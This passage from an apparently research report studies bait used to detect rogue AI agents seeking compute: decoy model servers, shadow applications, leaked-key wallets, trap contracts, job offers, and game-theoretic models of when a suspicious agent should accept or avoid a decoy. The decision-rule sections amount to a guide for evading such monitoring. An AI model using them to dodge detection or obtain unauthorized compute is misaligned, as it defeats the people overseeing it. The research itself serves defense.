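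A credit is only as believable as the company that has to honor it. A hundred dollars of credit from an unknown seller may be worth nothing, while the same amount from an established provider is immediately useful. Credit therefore suits a defender that is a cloud company or works with one. It may also cost the cloud company less than its face value, because providing the computing power costs less than the price customers are charged, and some customers never use their credit.

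False positives would probably be worse for a decoy credit offer than for a decoy rental. An honest person has even less reason to refuse free credit than a cheap GPU, and some people open several accounts to collect it repeatedly. Providers can limit repeat claims by requiring a payment card, but this also stops agents that don't have one. Akamai requires a card on the account even though customers can pay in advance through PayPal.

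A defender could avoid most of these claimants by not advertising the credit. A code for unused credit, left in an internal file that no employee needs, would work as a canary. Anyone who redeemed it must have read the file, or got the code from someone who had, and decided to use credit that belonged to somebody else. Redeeming the code would therefore be stronger evidence of misuse than an ordinary rental. But the code could catch only an agent that had already reached the company's files, while a public offer might attract one from anywhere.

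The closest field evidence on free credit concerns free access to language models.

### Decoy model servers

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default, so anyone who finds a server left open to the internet can use its model at the owner's expense. The search engine Shodan lists nearly 20,000 such servers. With so many real ones, a visitor would have little reason to suspect the four decoys.

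The decoys had no model behind them, so they were cheap to run and gave visitors no real computing power. A simple version gave fixed answers, while a more detailed one tracked each visitor's earlier requests, repeated phrases on demand and did sums. Both delayed their responses to match a real server. Elzer and colleagues ran each version on a commercial cloud and on a university network for 84 days, ending on 20 September 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses.

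About 79% of the interactions only asked for the server's version or for information about its models. Another 19% tried to use a model, and more than half of their prompts were simple sums. Elzer and colleagues think these prompts probably tested whether the server worked or what its model could do. Many visitors apparently test free compute first, and if a decoy fails an easy check, they may leave before doing anything revealing.

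Some visitors also tried to install cryptocurrency miners, read stored passwords, and download models altered to stop refusing requests. Someone planted a message in a decoy requesting a Bitcoin donation. In 172 cases, visitors told the model to pretend to be a particular, more capable model. Somebody may have been reselling free access under the more capable model's name, much like the service that listed a honeypot in the August incident, but the log doesn't show whether this happened.

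Very few visitors used the decoys for anything productive. Only 51 of roughly 56,000 prompts asked for code. Visitors may have been compiling lists of servers for later, found the answers useless, or recognized the decoys.

The extra detail made little difference to how many addresses visited. The two detailed decoys attracted 1,859 addresses and the two simple ones attracted 1,799, and visitors returned to the detailed ones slightly more often. The simple decoys recorded more than twice as many interactions, but much of that came from a few very persistent addresses, including one that sent 63,690.

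### Why the logs don't show who was there

Elzer and colleagues did not try to separate AI agents from scripts and people, and their records would make this hard to do afterwards. The decoys identified visitors by network address and the name their software reported. Several visitors can share an address, one visitor can use many addresses, and software can report any name. A typical address also sent only two or three requests to a decoy, which leaves little behavior to judge.

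AI agents are harder to identify on a model server than on a login server. Visitors to a login server type commands, so their speed and mistakes can suggest whether they are people or machines. Requests to a model server normally come from a program, whether a student, a criminal or an AI agent is responsible. Some visitors included tools for reading files or checking the time in their requests to the decoy, which suggests that they wanted to run an agent on the model but doesn't show that an agent sent the request.

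In one group of requests, somebody tried five times to create a model called Drakonchik, with long instructions in English and Russian. One version told the model that it had a soul and that its brothers had woken up inside machines. The model was to recruit students for a "sovereign AI research consortium" by offering them paid work and access to compute. Either a rogue agent gathering help or a person who enjoys science fiction might write something like this. Elzer and colleagues interpret it as role-play that attempts to manipulate people, but they don't identify who or what wrote it.

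A decoy rental would give a defender somewhat more behavior to observe, because a customer fills in forms, makes a payment and uses a machine for hours. The defender could also add tests for AI visitors that other researchers have tried, such as planted instructions, but these could make the decoy easier to recognize.

### Decoys planned from source code

A defender who owns a real service can base the decoys on it. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 do this for web applications. One copy of the model read an application's source code, examined a test version and listed the places an attacker was likely to try. Another designed fake pages, fake credentials and hints that led to them. Planning typically took 7 to 16 minutes and cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application.

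If a visitor used a decoy or attacked one of the places on the list, a router sent all the visitor's later requests to a shadow, an isolated copy of the application that held a fake secret. The shadow was a working copy, so it avoided most of the problems of imitation.

Roh and colleagues tested the defense against Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were already using in 2026. ARTEX ran on a DeepSeek model.

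| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised without defense | Compromised with planned decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to develop the defense | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0, with 31 valid runs |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

In 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the shadow.

The decoys were only partly responsible for the defense's results. In the valid ARTEX runs with this defense, 28 of 51 visitors were detected when they attacked a place on the list, and the other 23 when they touched a decoy or fake page. Roh and colleagues did not compare the system with one that only blocked the same requests, so it is unclear how much protection the deception added. They also tested a version with stricter router rules and a language model that invented more bait during the attack. They found no significant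 difference, so more elaborate bait was not clearly more effective.

ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys, while Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 runs. The instructions had told both attackers to distrust convenient shortcuts. The attackers used different models, software and ways of reporting, so the comparison doesn't show that a more capable model is harder to fool. In five of the 30 runs, ARTEX also called something else a decoy. Those runs don't show whether recognizing one decoy made it warier of the others, because Roh and colleagues did not work out the order in which it met them. An agent comparing several GPU offers might likewise suspect one decoy and accept another.

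A cloud company could similarly base bait on its real sign-up and billing systems, so that a fake credit matched its genuine ones, and then move a suspected customer to isolated machines. This is conjecture, and suspects may be harder to identify in compute rental. Most visitors to these web applications revealed themselves by attacking, whereas an agent that rents a GPU and pays for it may do nothing that looks like an attack.

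The experiment also made visitors easy to follow, because each attacker had its own connection to the router. An agent on a real platform could open a second account and start again as an unknown customer. Roh and colleagues did not test attackers that changed identity or followed a procedure for detecting decoys. Their only check on ordinary users was a program that followed links. The router never sent this program to the shadow, but that is weak evidence about where it would send real customers.

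### Giving the decoy a story

*HoneyContent* (Pappa and Roberts, 2026) proposes surrounding decoys with a coherent story that makes them seem authentic to human and AI attackers. For a GPU rental, the story might be that a small company bought too many chips for a project that failed. The company's website, the age of the hardware and the terms of sale would have to fit that story.

Pappa and Roberts draw on two theories of how people judge information. According to warranting theory, people trust a claim about someone more if that person could not easily have arranged it. According to signaling theory, a signal is more convincing when it is hard to fake. Both theories suggest that a news report or an independent review would help a decoy more than another page on its own site, but these are also the hardest parts to produce without deceiving people outside the experiment.

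The evidence in *HoneyContent* is thin. It is a position paper, and its example is an industry scenario that Pappa and Roberts describe as anecdotal support. They adapt ideas about human judgment to AI attackers, partly by analogy with research in which agents received false messages that a task was already complete. The idea that a story makes an agent more likely to rent from a decoy is still a conjecture.

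A story could make a decoy less convincing. When Vero and colleagues told their decoys to persuade attacking agents that an application was secure, the agents recognized the decoys more often. A language-model agent can quickly check each added detail against the rest of the offer. But an agent that compares sellers only by price and specifications may never read the story.

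## How bait wallets and payment offers differ

A decoy GPU rental takes money from an agent, but a defender can also use money as the bait. The agent might find a cryptocurrency wallet whose secret key seems to have leaked, a program that seems to hold money anyone can take, or an offer of paid work. The agent could spend any money it took on compute from a real seller.

Wallets and contracts work differently from rentals because they use a blockchain, the shared public record behind a cryptocurrency. The record shows every account's balance and transfers, but not its owner. Anyone who knows an account's private key, a long secret number, can spend its money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules, without a person approving each payment.

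| Bait | What the agent does to take it | What the defender sees | Innocent reasons to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet with a leaked key | Uses the key to send the money to another account | The time, the amount and the receiving account | Few, such as moving the money to safety |
| Contract that seems to give money away | Sends the contract the request that seems to release the money | The same, and the exact request | It may look like a game or lottery |
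| Paid work | Replies to the client, does the job and gives payment details | Messages, the finished work and the payment details | Many, since the work is lawful |

### Wallets with leaked keys

The closest thing to a field trial of bait wallets is *Conning the Crypto Conman* (2024), a study of scammers who pose as support staff and ask people for their keys. The researchers created 100 wallets on Ethereum, a large blockchain, put $1.26 in each and gave the keys to scammers. The scammers emptied 35 of the wallets into 26 accounts. Nine scammers asked for a larger deposit, between $500 and $3,500. They may have thought $1.26 wasn't worth stealing, or hoped to get more from someone who seemed gullible.

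Real money makes a bait wallet credible because an agent can check the balance, which the defender can't fake. But a thief who has the wallet's key can take the money and keep it. The 35 thefts cost the researchers about $44. With $500 in each wallet, the same thefts would have cost $17,500, and the larger balances would probably have attracted more thieves.

A defender can avoid this loss by keeping the key and only pretending to let visitors use the account. For *Towards a First Step to Understand the Cryptocurrency Stealing Attack on Ethereum*, Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2019) ran a decoy Ethereum server with a real, funded account for six months. When a visitor ordered a transfer, the server logged the receiving account and returned a made-up transaction number, but sent nothing. They identified 36 groups of thieves, who used 59 accounts. Because no money was sent, a thief who looked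 for the transaction on the blockchain would not have found it, which made the decoy easier to recognize.

Other thieves may also reach a leaked key before any rogue agent does. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports that somebody misused cloud passwords within a minute of researchers planting them on a public code-sharing site. Thieves might use a publicly posted wallet key just as quickly, which would reveal little about AI agents. As with a code for unused credit, leaving the key in a private file would be a better test.

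The agent that reads a bait key may not be the one that takes the money. Coinspeaker's *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* describes University of California research on routers, services that pass messages between agents and the models they use. A malicious router can intercept those messages, and in one documented case ether, Ethereum's currency, was moved out of a researcher's wallet. If an authorized agent opened a file containing a bait key, a router could steal the money and make the agent look guilty.

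### Contracts that seem to give money away

The best evidence that bait money catches would-be thieves comes from contracts set up by scammers. *The Art of The Scam* (Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) studied contracts that appear to contain a mistake that would let anyone withdraw the money inside. The victim first has to send some ether, which a hidden feature then keeps. Cryptocurrency users call these contracts honeypots, but "trap contracts" is a clearer name here because their purpose is to take money from visitors rather than detect them.

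One type appears to pay out its whole balance to anyone who sends at least that much. If $B$ is the bait and $v$ is the victim's payment, the victim expects the contract to check whether

$$v \ge B.$$

But Ethereum adds the payment to the balance before the contract's code runs, so the contract actually checks whether

$$v \ge B + v.$$

This can't be true while the contract holds any bait. The victim gets nothing back, and the scammer can later withdraw both the bait and the victim's payment.

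Torres and colleagues wrote a program to find eight types of trap and ran it on the roughly two million contracts put on Ethereum by October 2018. It flagged 690, many of them copies. The researchers could read the source code of 323 distinct flagged contracts and confirmed by hand that 282 were traps. These had caught 240 victims, counted by account, and earned their creators $90,118.

Only about 37% of the traps caught a victim, and 71% of those caught just one, while a single contract caught 97 of the 240 victims. Torres and colleagues suggest that few traps caught a second victim because people look at earlier transactions before sending money. Another possible reason is that the creators usually emptied a trap within a day of its first catch, which left no bait. Eight accounts fell for more than one trap, and one of them fell for four.

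Some victims weren't trying to steal. Torres and colleagues point out that one type of trap can look like a simple lottery, so an honest player might lose money to it. A defender who copied these designs would also be keeping other people's deposits. A safer design would let the taker keep a small sum and record where it went, although the defender would lose the bait.

Trap contracts are still in use. *TrapHunter* (2026) examined incidents up to January 2026 and found 36 contracts for trap tokens (digital coins with malicious code in their contracts), which together had cost victims about $2.8 million. Some of those victims may have been ordinary investors, so the figure is weaker evidence of how well bait attracts thieves.

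AI agents can now exploit contracts for money. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents copies of real contracts that people had attacked. The best setup exploited 43.7% of them, and the top agent made $57.4 million in simulated profit across 200 cases, at $2.39 per case. At that cost, an agent would lose money by attacking a contract that held $1.26. It would also have better targets. Anthropic gives the example of Balancer, a trading application from which an attacker stole more than $120 million in November 2025.

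### A record that both sides can read

After an agent takes bait money, a defender can trace the money from account to account without access to the agent's machine. If the agent paid a compute provider directly, the trail might lead to the machines it was running on. But the trail can quickly become useless. The scammers in *Conning the Crypto Conman* soon moved the payments they received to other accounts, and one of their accounts was in a cluster of thousands that probably belonged to an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for its customers. An outsider who traces money to an exchange usually can't tell which customer received it.

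The agent can read the same record before it takes anything. A writer for the blockchain software company Consensys investigated strangers who had sent recovery phrases in private messages while pretending to need help. One wallet held $1,600 in obscure tokens but no money for the transaction fee. Anyone who sends the fee loses it, because automated programs move it out immediately. The writer had already seen this pattern in the history of a similar wallet, where many small deposits had been moved out as soon as they arrived, always to the same two accounts.

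Computers can look for such patterns too. *A Data Science Approach for Honeypot Detection in Ethereum* (2019) proposed training a model to identify trap contracts from their transactions as well as their code. This is a problem for defenders because they can't delete a blockchain's history. If one account funded a hundred bait wallets, the record would link them all and show when someone had emptied one. The owner of a decoy rental, however, can keep its payment records private.

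The record helps an agent only if the agent checks it. In the wallet case, OpenAI's model searched a blockchain for money, which is a different task from looking for signs of a trap.

### Whether models notice fraud

Models often miss a deceptive contract when they can't read its original code. *The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) tested 22 models on 13 contracts written for the study. Most contained a drain, a hidden way for the contract's owner to take everyone's deposits. The models had no tools and saw only bytecode, the form of the program that the blockchain runs. They found 41% of the undisguised drains and 21% of the disguised ones. When the drain was spread across the program's structure rather than covered by misleading text, they found 11%.

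In a smaller test with eight models, providing the original code raised the detection rate from 41.7% to 97.9%. A defender who published a bait contract's code would therefore give a capable agent a good chance of understanding it. Keeping the code private would make the contract harder to understand, but might also deter careful agents.

Some models in Schefold's study described the drain correctly but called it harmless, especially when the contract contained a fake audit report with an innocent explanation. Schefold calls this rationalization. It differs from the recognition-action gap because these models didn't identify the drain as a trap.

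Agents that shop and fill in forms for people also fall for fraud. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and had agents based on six models carry out ordinary tasks on them.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Scam sites where the agent completed the harmful step | 11% to 35%, depending on the model |
| The same, when the site wanted a payment | 28% |
| The same, when the site wanted passwords, card details or wallet access | 2% |
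| Scam sites identified when asked directly | 97% |
| Harmful steps taken after the agent had mentioned a specific risk | 45% |

The agents that voiced a concern but went ahead anyway mostly explained that the user had asked for the task. A rogue agent spending its own money wouldn't have that excuse, so it might be more careful. But telling three of the models that their payments were real and irreversible lowered the rate by only 1 percentage point, while a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams lowered it by 24 points.

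Wu and colleagues also told two of the models they could consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 runs. If agents treated bait wallets the same way, most would never read the wallet's history. However, an agent trying to steal cryptocurrency may be more used to looking at blockchains than an agent booking a holiday rental.

### Being cheated and being watched

An agent can be good at spotting scams and bad at spotting bait, or the reverse, because spotting a scam requires judging whether it will lose something, while spotting bait requires judging whether somebody made the offer to see who takes it.

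A bait wallet can really pay out, so an agent that checked only for fraud could confirm that the money existed, move it and see it arrive without realizing that the offer was bait. An agent's score on a scam test therefore doesn't show whether it would recognize bait.

An agent might also avoid bait because it mistakes the bait for a scam. The wallet company MetaMask warns its users about strangers who share the recovery phrase of a wallet that seems to hold $6,000. A model that has learned from such warnings could leave a bait wallet alone without considering whether it is monitored. The defender's log would be empty whether the agent feared a scam or suspected monitoring. To reassure an agent that fears a scam, the defender would have to show that the money can be moved, but that wouldn't help with an agent that suspects a defender is watching.

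Agents' suspicion of being monitored has mostly come up in hacking tests. Pasquini and colleagues mention attack agents that can skip machines they suspect are honeypots, but there appears to be no similar work on wallets. Anyone can see every transfer on a public blockchain, so a careful agent may accept being watched and worry only about whether an observer could connect the account to it.

### Offers of paid work

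A paid job is the least suspicious of the three kinds of bait, because the agent doesn't have to steal anything and clients normally want to see the results. The defender also gets more to study. If the job involves writing, the defender could try to identify the model from the text, as Pasquini and colleagues did with hacking agents. The defender risks little money, because it can pay after the work arrives.

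The drawback of payment offers is that almost everyone who responds will be innocent. People look for work online, some of them use AI to do it, and an owner may have told an agent to earn money. A completed job shows at most that an AI probably did the work.

The closest test is the group of job scams in *ScamWorld*. GPT-5.6 Luna completed the harmful step on none of these sites, while the most easily deceived model did so on 48%. One agent noticed that a site charged $8 to activate a work account, and paid it. But those sites took money from the worker, while a bait job would pay, so an agent that had learned to refuse jobs with fees would have no reason to refuse the bait.

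Checking the work on bait jobs could cost far more than paying for it. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) reports that the median payment in its data on AI agents was $0.007, and that having a person review it would cost 143 times as much, or about $1. At those rates, a thousand bait jobs would cost $7 in payments and about $1,000 in reviews. A defender could offer more per job, but higher pay would also attract more people.

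### What verified identity would add

If payment systems tied every agent's account to a verified person or company, a defender whose offer was taken could contact them and ask whether the agent had permission, which a blockchain can't show. For *Conning the Crypto Conman*, researchers gave PayPal 101 email addresses that scammers had used for payments. PayPal used its private customer records to find 294 more accounts linked to those addresses.

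However, a verified name doesn't prove good behavior. Srivastava and Paul, who work for the payments company Gordon AI, list 20 kinds of fraud against agents, and in six of them the other party is who it claims to be. An agent with a verified owner may also be acting without the owner's knowledge, and tracing one that uses a stolen account would lead the defender to the theft victim.

The defender would also have to identify itself. An agent could look up the name behind a job or payment, and a security company's name might reveal that the offer is bait. A rogue agent without a verified account would probably stick to anonymous cryptocurrency, where accepting an offer would still reveal little more than an account number.

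## When taking a suspected offer still pays

An agent that takes bait by copying its own weights onto a defender's machine gives away far more than one that only accepts an anonymous payment. An agent that suspects bait can weigh such losses against what it would gain from a real offer, and it may reasonably accept an offer it thinks could be a decoy.

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI agents weigh compute offers in this way. The rule below describes how an agent would choose if it did. The numbers are illustrative unless a source is named.

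### The break-even point

Let $p$ be the probability, in the agent's judgment, that an offer is a decoy. Let $V$ be what the agent gains by accepting a real offer and $L$ what it loses by accepting a decoy, both compared with declining. Its expected gain from accepting is

$$(1-p)\,V - p\,L.$$

Declining gains nothing, so the agent should accept when this is above zero, which means when

$$p < \frac{V}{V+L}.$$

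If the loss from taking a decoy equals the gain from taking a real offer, the agent should accept any offer that is more likely to be real than not. If the loss is nine times the gain, it should accept only when the chance of a decoy is below 10%.

The agent's loss includes the money it paid and any further consequences of being noticed, such as losing other accounts that the defender traces. If the defender only keeps a log and never acts on it, the agent loses very little, and it has no reason to decline even if it strongly suspects the offer is bait.

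Some decoys also pay out, such as a rental with a working GPU or a funded wallet. If the agent gets a benefit $G$ from the decoy before it suffers the loss, and $L$ is larger than $G$, the break-even point rises to

$$\frac{V}{V+L-G}.$$

A decoy that delivers real hardware gives an agent less reason to avoid it, even if the agent recognizes it as a decoy. If the decoy delivers everything a real seller would, the break-even probability that the offer is a decoy rises from 33% to 50% when the loss is twice the gain, but only from 10% to about 11% when the loss is nine times the gain.

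### A worked example

The agent's estimate of $p$ starts from the decoy share, $s$, and changes with what the agent notices. Suppose a warning sign, such as an odd payment page, appears on a fraction $a$ of decoys and a fraction $b$ of real offers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an offer with the sign is a decoy is

$$p = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}.$$

For an offer without the sign, $1-a$ and $1-b$ replace $a$ and $b$.

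Suppose 2% of offers are decoys, the sign appears on 60% of decoys and 5% of real offers, and $L$ is nine times $V$, so the break-even point is 10%. Among 1,000 offers, the agent would meet:

| | Decoys | Real offers | Chance of a decoy | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 12 | 49 | 19.7% | Decline |
| Without the sign | 8 | 931 | 0.85% | Accept |

About four in five of the offers the agent declines are real. The agent is still right to decline them, because it loses as much from one decoy as it gains from nine real offers.

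The agent will also accept eight decoys in every thousand offers it meets, because they don't carry the sign. Each new offer therefore has a 0.8% chance of catching it, and the chance that a decoy has caught it after $n$ offers is

$$1 - (1-0.008)^n.$$

The chance that the agent has rented from the defender at least once is about 33% after 50 offers and 55% after 100. If it had ignored the sign and accepted every offer, the chance would be 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. Caution delays the first rental from the defender, but an agent that makes the best choice on every offer will still probably rent from the defender eventually.

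### Detection against deterrence

Adding decoys may not get a defender more catches, because the agent's best choice changes as the decoy share rises. Below about 0.9%, even an offer with the sign is less than 10% likely to be a decoy, so the agent should ignore the sign and accept every offer. Above about 21%, even an offer without the sign is more than 10% likely to be a decoy, so the agent should reject them all.

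| Decoy share | Offers the agent accepts | Chance that a decoy catches it within 50 offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All | 22% |
| 0.9% | All | 36% |
| 1% | Those without the sign | 18% |
| 2% | Those without the sign | 33% |
| 10% | Those without the sign | 87% |
| 20% | Those without the sign | 98% |
| 22% | None | 0% |

Adding decoys doesn't always make catching the agent more likely. Raising the share of decoys from 0.9% to 1% halves the chance of catching it, because the agent now does better by heeding the sign. As the share rises further, the chance climbs to nearly 100%, then drops to zero.

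Above 21%, baiting deters the agent but doesn't detect it. That would suit a defender who mainly wants to keep rogue agents away from rented compute, but would be useless to one who wants to know whether any exist. A deterred agent may also look for compute elsewhere, for example by breaking into other people's machines.

Making 21% of offers decoys would take about 27 decoys for every 100 real offers, which seems impractical across the whole GPU market. But an agent's risk depends on the share of decoys among the offers it would consider. If only a few dozen sellers skip the identity check, a defender with ten decoys might deter agents that can't pass the check.

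### Agents with much or little to lose

The agent in the example doesn't need a precise figure for its loss. With a 2% decoy share, it should accept only offers without the sign if the loss is between about 4 and 116 times the gain. If the loss is smaller, it should accept offers with the sign too, and if the loss is larger, it should decline everything.

A short-lived agent may well fall below the lower limit. If it expects its operators to shut it down tonight, losing a rented machine or an account does it little harm, and it has no time to look for a safer seller, so it should accept even offers that it thinks are quite likely to be bait.

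A patient agent with copies already running elsewhere has no urgent need for the offer and can wait for a better one. It could be above the upper limit if a defender who caught it at one rental could trace its other copies.

Patience alone doesn't make it worthwhile for an agent to refuse every offer, though. The agent must also have something to lose besides future rentals. An agent that avoids the sign would complete about 116 real rentals, on average, before its first decoy. If future rentals are all it can lose, its loss is at most about 116 times the gain from one rental, which is no more than the break-even point. Refusing every offer would preserve its chance to rent, but it would never get any compute.

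If agents do choose this way, bait will mostly catch those that are in a hurry or have little to protect. The defender's log would then be an unrepresentative sample of rogue agents, and the established agents that a defender most wants to find would be the most likely to be missing from it.

A patient agent can also check an offer before taking it. In the example, a perfect test would be worth up to 80% of $V$ on an offer with the sign, because most of those offers are real and the agent would otherwise turn them down. The test would be worth only about 8% of $V$ on an offer without the sign. A careful agent should therefore spend most of its checking effort on offers with the sign.

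In *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007) worked out a similar choice for human hackers who begin to suspect a honeypot partway through an attack. In their example, scouting and breaking into a machine takes 31 minutes, and a honeypot is worth a fifth as much to the hacker as a real machine. A hacker who thinks the machine is equally likely to be real or a honeypot should start again elsewhere if more than about 60% of the work remains, and otherwise finish. When half of all machines are honeypots, a perfect test for honeypots is worth running only if it takes less than about four and a half minutes.

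The timing of a suspicion may also matter for compute offers. An agent that has already paid, uploaded its files and started a job has less to gain by leaving than one that has only read the price list, so it might stay with a seller it would have declined at the start.

### Where the assumptions fail

The figures for repeated exposure apply to an agent that keeps needing new sellers. If it needs only one rental, the chance that a decoy catches it is 0.85%, compared with 55% for an agent that works through 100 offers. An agent that finds a real seller and stays with it is nearly as safe. Repeated exposure is more dangerous for an agent that has to keep moving, for example because sellers close its accounts or run out of GPUs.

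The example also treats the decoys as independent. Suppose instead that a defender builds them all from one template, so there is a 60% chance that they all have the sign and a 40% chance that none do. The agent's estimate for a single offer stays the same, but the chance that a decoy catches it within 100 offers falls from 55% to about 35%, because there is a 60% chance that the agent avoids every decoy.

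The agent also has to guess the decoy share. If it believes a quarter of offers are decoys when the true figure is 2%, it will decline everything. If it believes the figure is 0.5%, it will accept offers with the sign. Agents' beliefs about baiting could therefore deter them more than the decoys do, which is one reason for defenders to consider disclosing the baiting.

Finally, an agent may not calculate whether an offer is worth taking. In the questionnaire study, models took about 73% of the traps they had voiced suspicion of. If the agent in the example accepted 73% of offers with the sign and all offers without it, its chance of being caught by a decoy within 50 offers would rise from 33% to 57%. It might also keep accepting offers after the decoy share passed 21%, in which case the defender would keep detecting it but wouldn't deter it.

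Human hackers don't always calculate either. Rowe and colleagues mention logs in which attackers failed repeatedly because they had committed to one approach. The researchers suggest replacing the sharp cutoff with a chance of giving up that rises gradually as the case for leaving gets stronger. A mixed population of rogue agents would probably look similarly gradual from outside, with the most cautious dropping out first as decoys became more common.

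### Games in which the defender responds

So far the decoys have been fixed, but a defender can change them in response to what agents do. Researchers study this with signaling games, in which one player knows something the other doesn't and chooses what to show, and the other acts on what it sees. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own.

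*A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) applies such a game to honeypots. Each system in a network is first assigned at random to be real or a honeypot. The defender knows which it is and can disguise either kind as the other. The attacker sees only how the system looks before choosing whether to attack.

Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, solved an adapted version. It has no equilibrium in which a system's appearance reveals what it is, because the attacker would then attack every real system and the defender would do better to disguise them. In the equilibria they found, the defender makes all the systems look alike, so the attacker decides from the share of honeypots alone, using the break-even rule above.

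As in the worked example, the change is sudden. When honeypots rise from 40% to 41% of the network, the attacker switches from attacking everything to attacking nothing, and the defender's payoff improves sharply. That break-even point implies that the attacker loses about one and a half times as much from attacking a honeypot as it gains from attacking a real system. The loss assumed for the rogue agent was much larger, at nine times the gain.

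In this game, the defender can disguise systems for free. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017), a survey by Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, describes a later game in which the defender has to pay for disguises. In some cases, the defender's best choice is to leave both real systems and honeypots undisguised. A convincing fake GPU rental also costs money, so some defenders might rationally settle for decoys that a careful agent can recognize.

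Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, added a detector that warns the attacker of possible deception. Real systems are normally busy and honeypots are normally idle, but the defender can run a program to make either look like the other. The detector raises an alarm on 90% of disguised systems and 30% of undisguised ones.

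If less than 19% of the systems are honeypots, the attacker should attack despite the alarm, just as the rogue agent ignored the sign when decoys were very rare. Between 19% and 67%, both sides do best by varying their behavior at random. When 28% are honeypots, for instance, the defender makes about half of the honeypots look busy and about 9% of the real systems look idle. The attacker trusts a system's appearance when there is no alarm and usually assumes the opposite when there is one.

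Real and decoy systems therefore look alike in equilibrium when honeypots are rare or very common. Between those extremes, the attacker can learn something from a system's appearance about whether it is real, but can never be certain from appearance alone.

An attacker's accurate detector can also help the defender. With 10% honeypots, the defender did best against the attacker with the most accurate detector, because that attacker heeded its alarms and attacked less. With 40%, the defender did best against the attacker with the least accurate detector. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders shouldn't always try to remove every clue, since clues can deter attackers. This is good advice for someone protecting real systems on the same network, but a defender who runs bait offers to find out whether rogue agents exist would get fewer log entries by following it.

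These defenders also control how the real systems look, whereas a defender with a decoy GPU rental can't disguise the genuine sellers. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the GPU rental case. Its defender can't change how the real systems look, and chooses only how many honeypots to add and how many of those should look like active systems, which are worth more to the attacker.

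With the payoffs in their example, and half of the real systems looking active, the equilibrium is:

| Share of honeypots | Active-looking systems attacked | Inactive-looking systems attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | All | All |
| 12% to 28% | 90% | All |
| Above 28% | 80% | None |

Attacks on active-looking systems continue even when honeypots are common, because the defender makes a smaller fraction of honeypots look active as their share rises. An active-looking system therefore stays about 21% likely to be a honeypot, which is the attacker's break-even point for such systems.

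A defender with many bait offers might use the same idea by making only some of them attractive. Agents would then keep taking the attractive ones even when decoys made up a share of offers that would otherwise drive them away. This is an inference from a game about industrial networks. Few agents would take the unattractive decoys, so those would have to be worth maintaining as a deterrent.

The defender's best share in this game is always next to one of the two points where the attacker's behavior changes. It was about 28% in the case above and just under 19% when 85% of the real systems looked active. A defender can't find these points without knowing what attackers stand to gain and lose. Nobody has such figures for rogue agents, and going slightly past the right point could leave a useful detector with no attacks to record.

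These results describe players who choose well and know the share of honeypots. *When AI Meets AI* (Li, 2026), a proposal for a student research project, outlines a game in which AI models play both attacker and defender. Li had not yet fixed the payoffs or run any experiments.

Xu and colleagues simulated players who had to learn their opponent's habits. When half of the real systems looked active, the attacker's behavior took roughly 10,000 rounds to stabilize. A rogue agent that loses everything to its first decoy has no later rounds to learn from, so it could learn only from what happened to other agents or from what people had written about bait.

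## Whether visible baiting teaches agents to be suspicious

A warning that decoys may be present changes how people and AI agents behave, even when it doesn't help them find the decoys. If defenders use bait offers widely, word of them will spread. An agent could learn about them from its instructions or surroundings, from published material in its training data, from training that penalizes taking bait, or from other agents.

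The evidence is strongest for warnings and comes from tests in which people or agents tried to break into computer systems. Nobody appears to have tested how agents respond to bait compute offers after being warned about them, so applying these results to such offers is an inference.

### What a warning did to professional testers

The largest experiment on warnings is the Tularosa study, in which 139 professional security testers each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated company network. Researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. For two groups, the network contained 50 decoys alongside its 50 real machines, and for the other two it contained no decoys. In each pair, the researchers told only one group that deception might be present on the network. The decoys responded to scans much as real machines did, but no attack on them could succeed.

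Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed the results of 123 testers. The two groups that had decoys, with 30 testers each, behaved quite differently:

| Groups with decoys | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the first contact with a decoy | 20.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Decoys targeted with the main attack tool, on average | 1.7 | 3.4 |
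| Testers who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 | 11 |
| Detected uses of the most popular exploit on real machines, on average | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The warned testers touched decoys sooner and targeted more of them, but only half as many tried to log in to one. They also made the least progress against the real machines. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that many of them went looking for the deception, and one admitted wasting a lot of time on it.

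Only one tester correctly identified any decoys. The researchers had warned this tester, who also mistook several real machines for decoys and reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot". Ferguson-Walter (2022) reports in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* that the warned testers misidentified 45% more machines than the unwarned ones.

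If rogue agents reacted the same way, a decoy GPU rental might get more visits but fewer payments after defenders announced that they were baiting. Trying to log in is probably the closest match for accepting an offer, since both go beyond looking around, and the warning halved the number of people who tried to log in.

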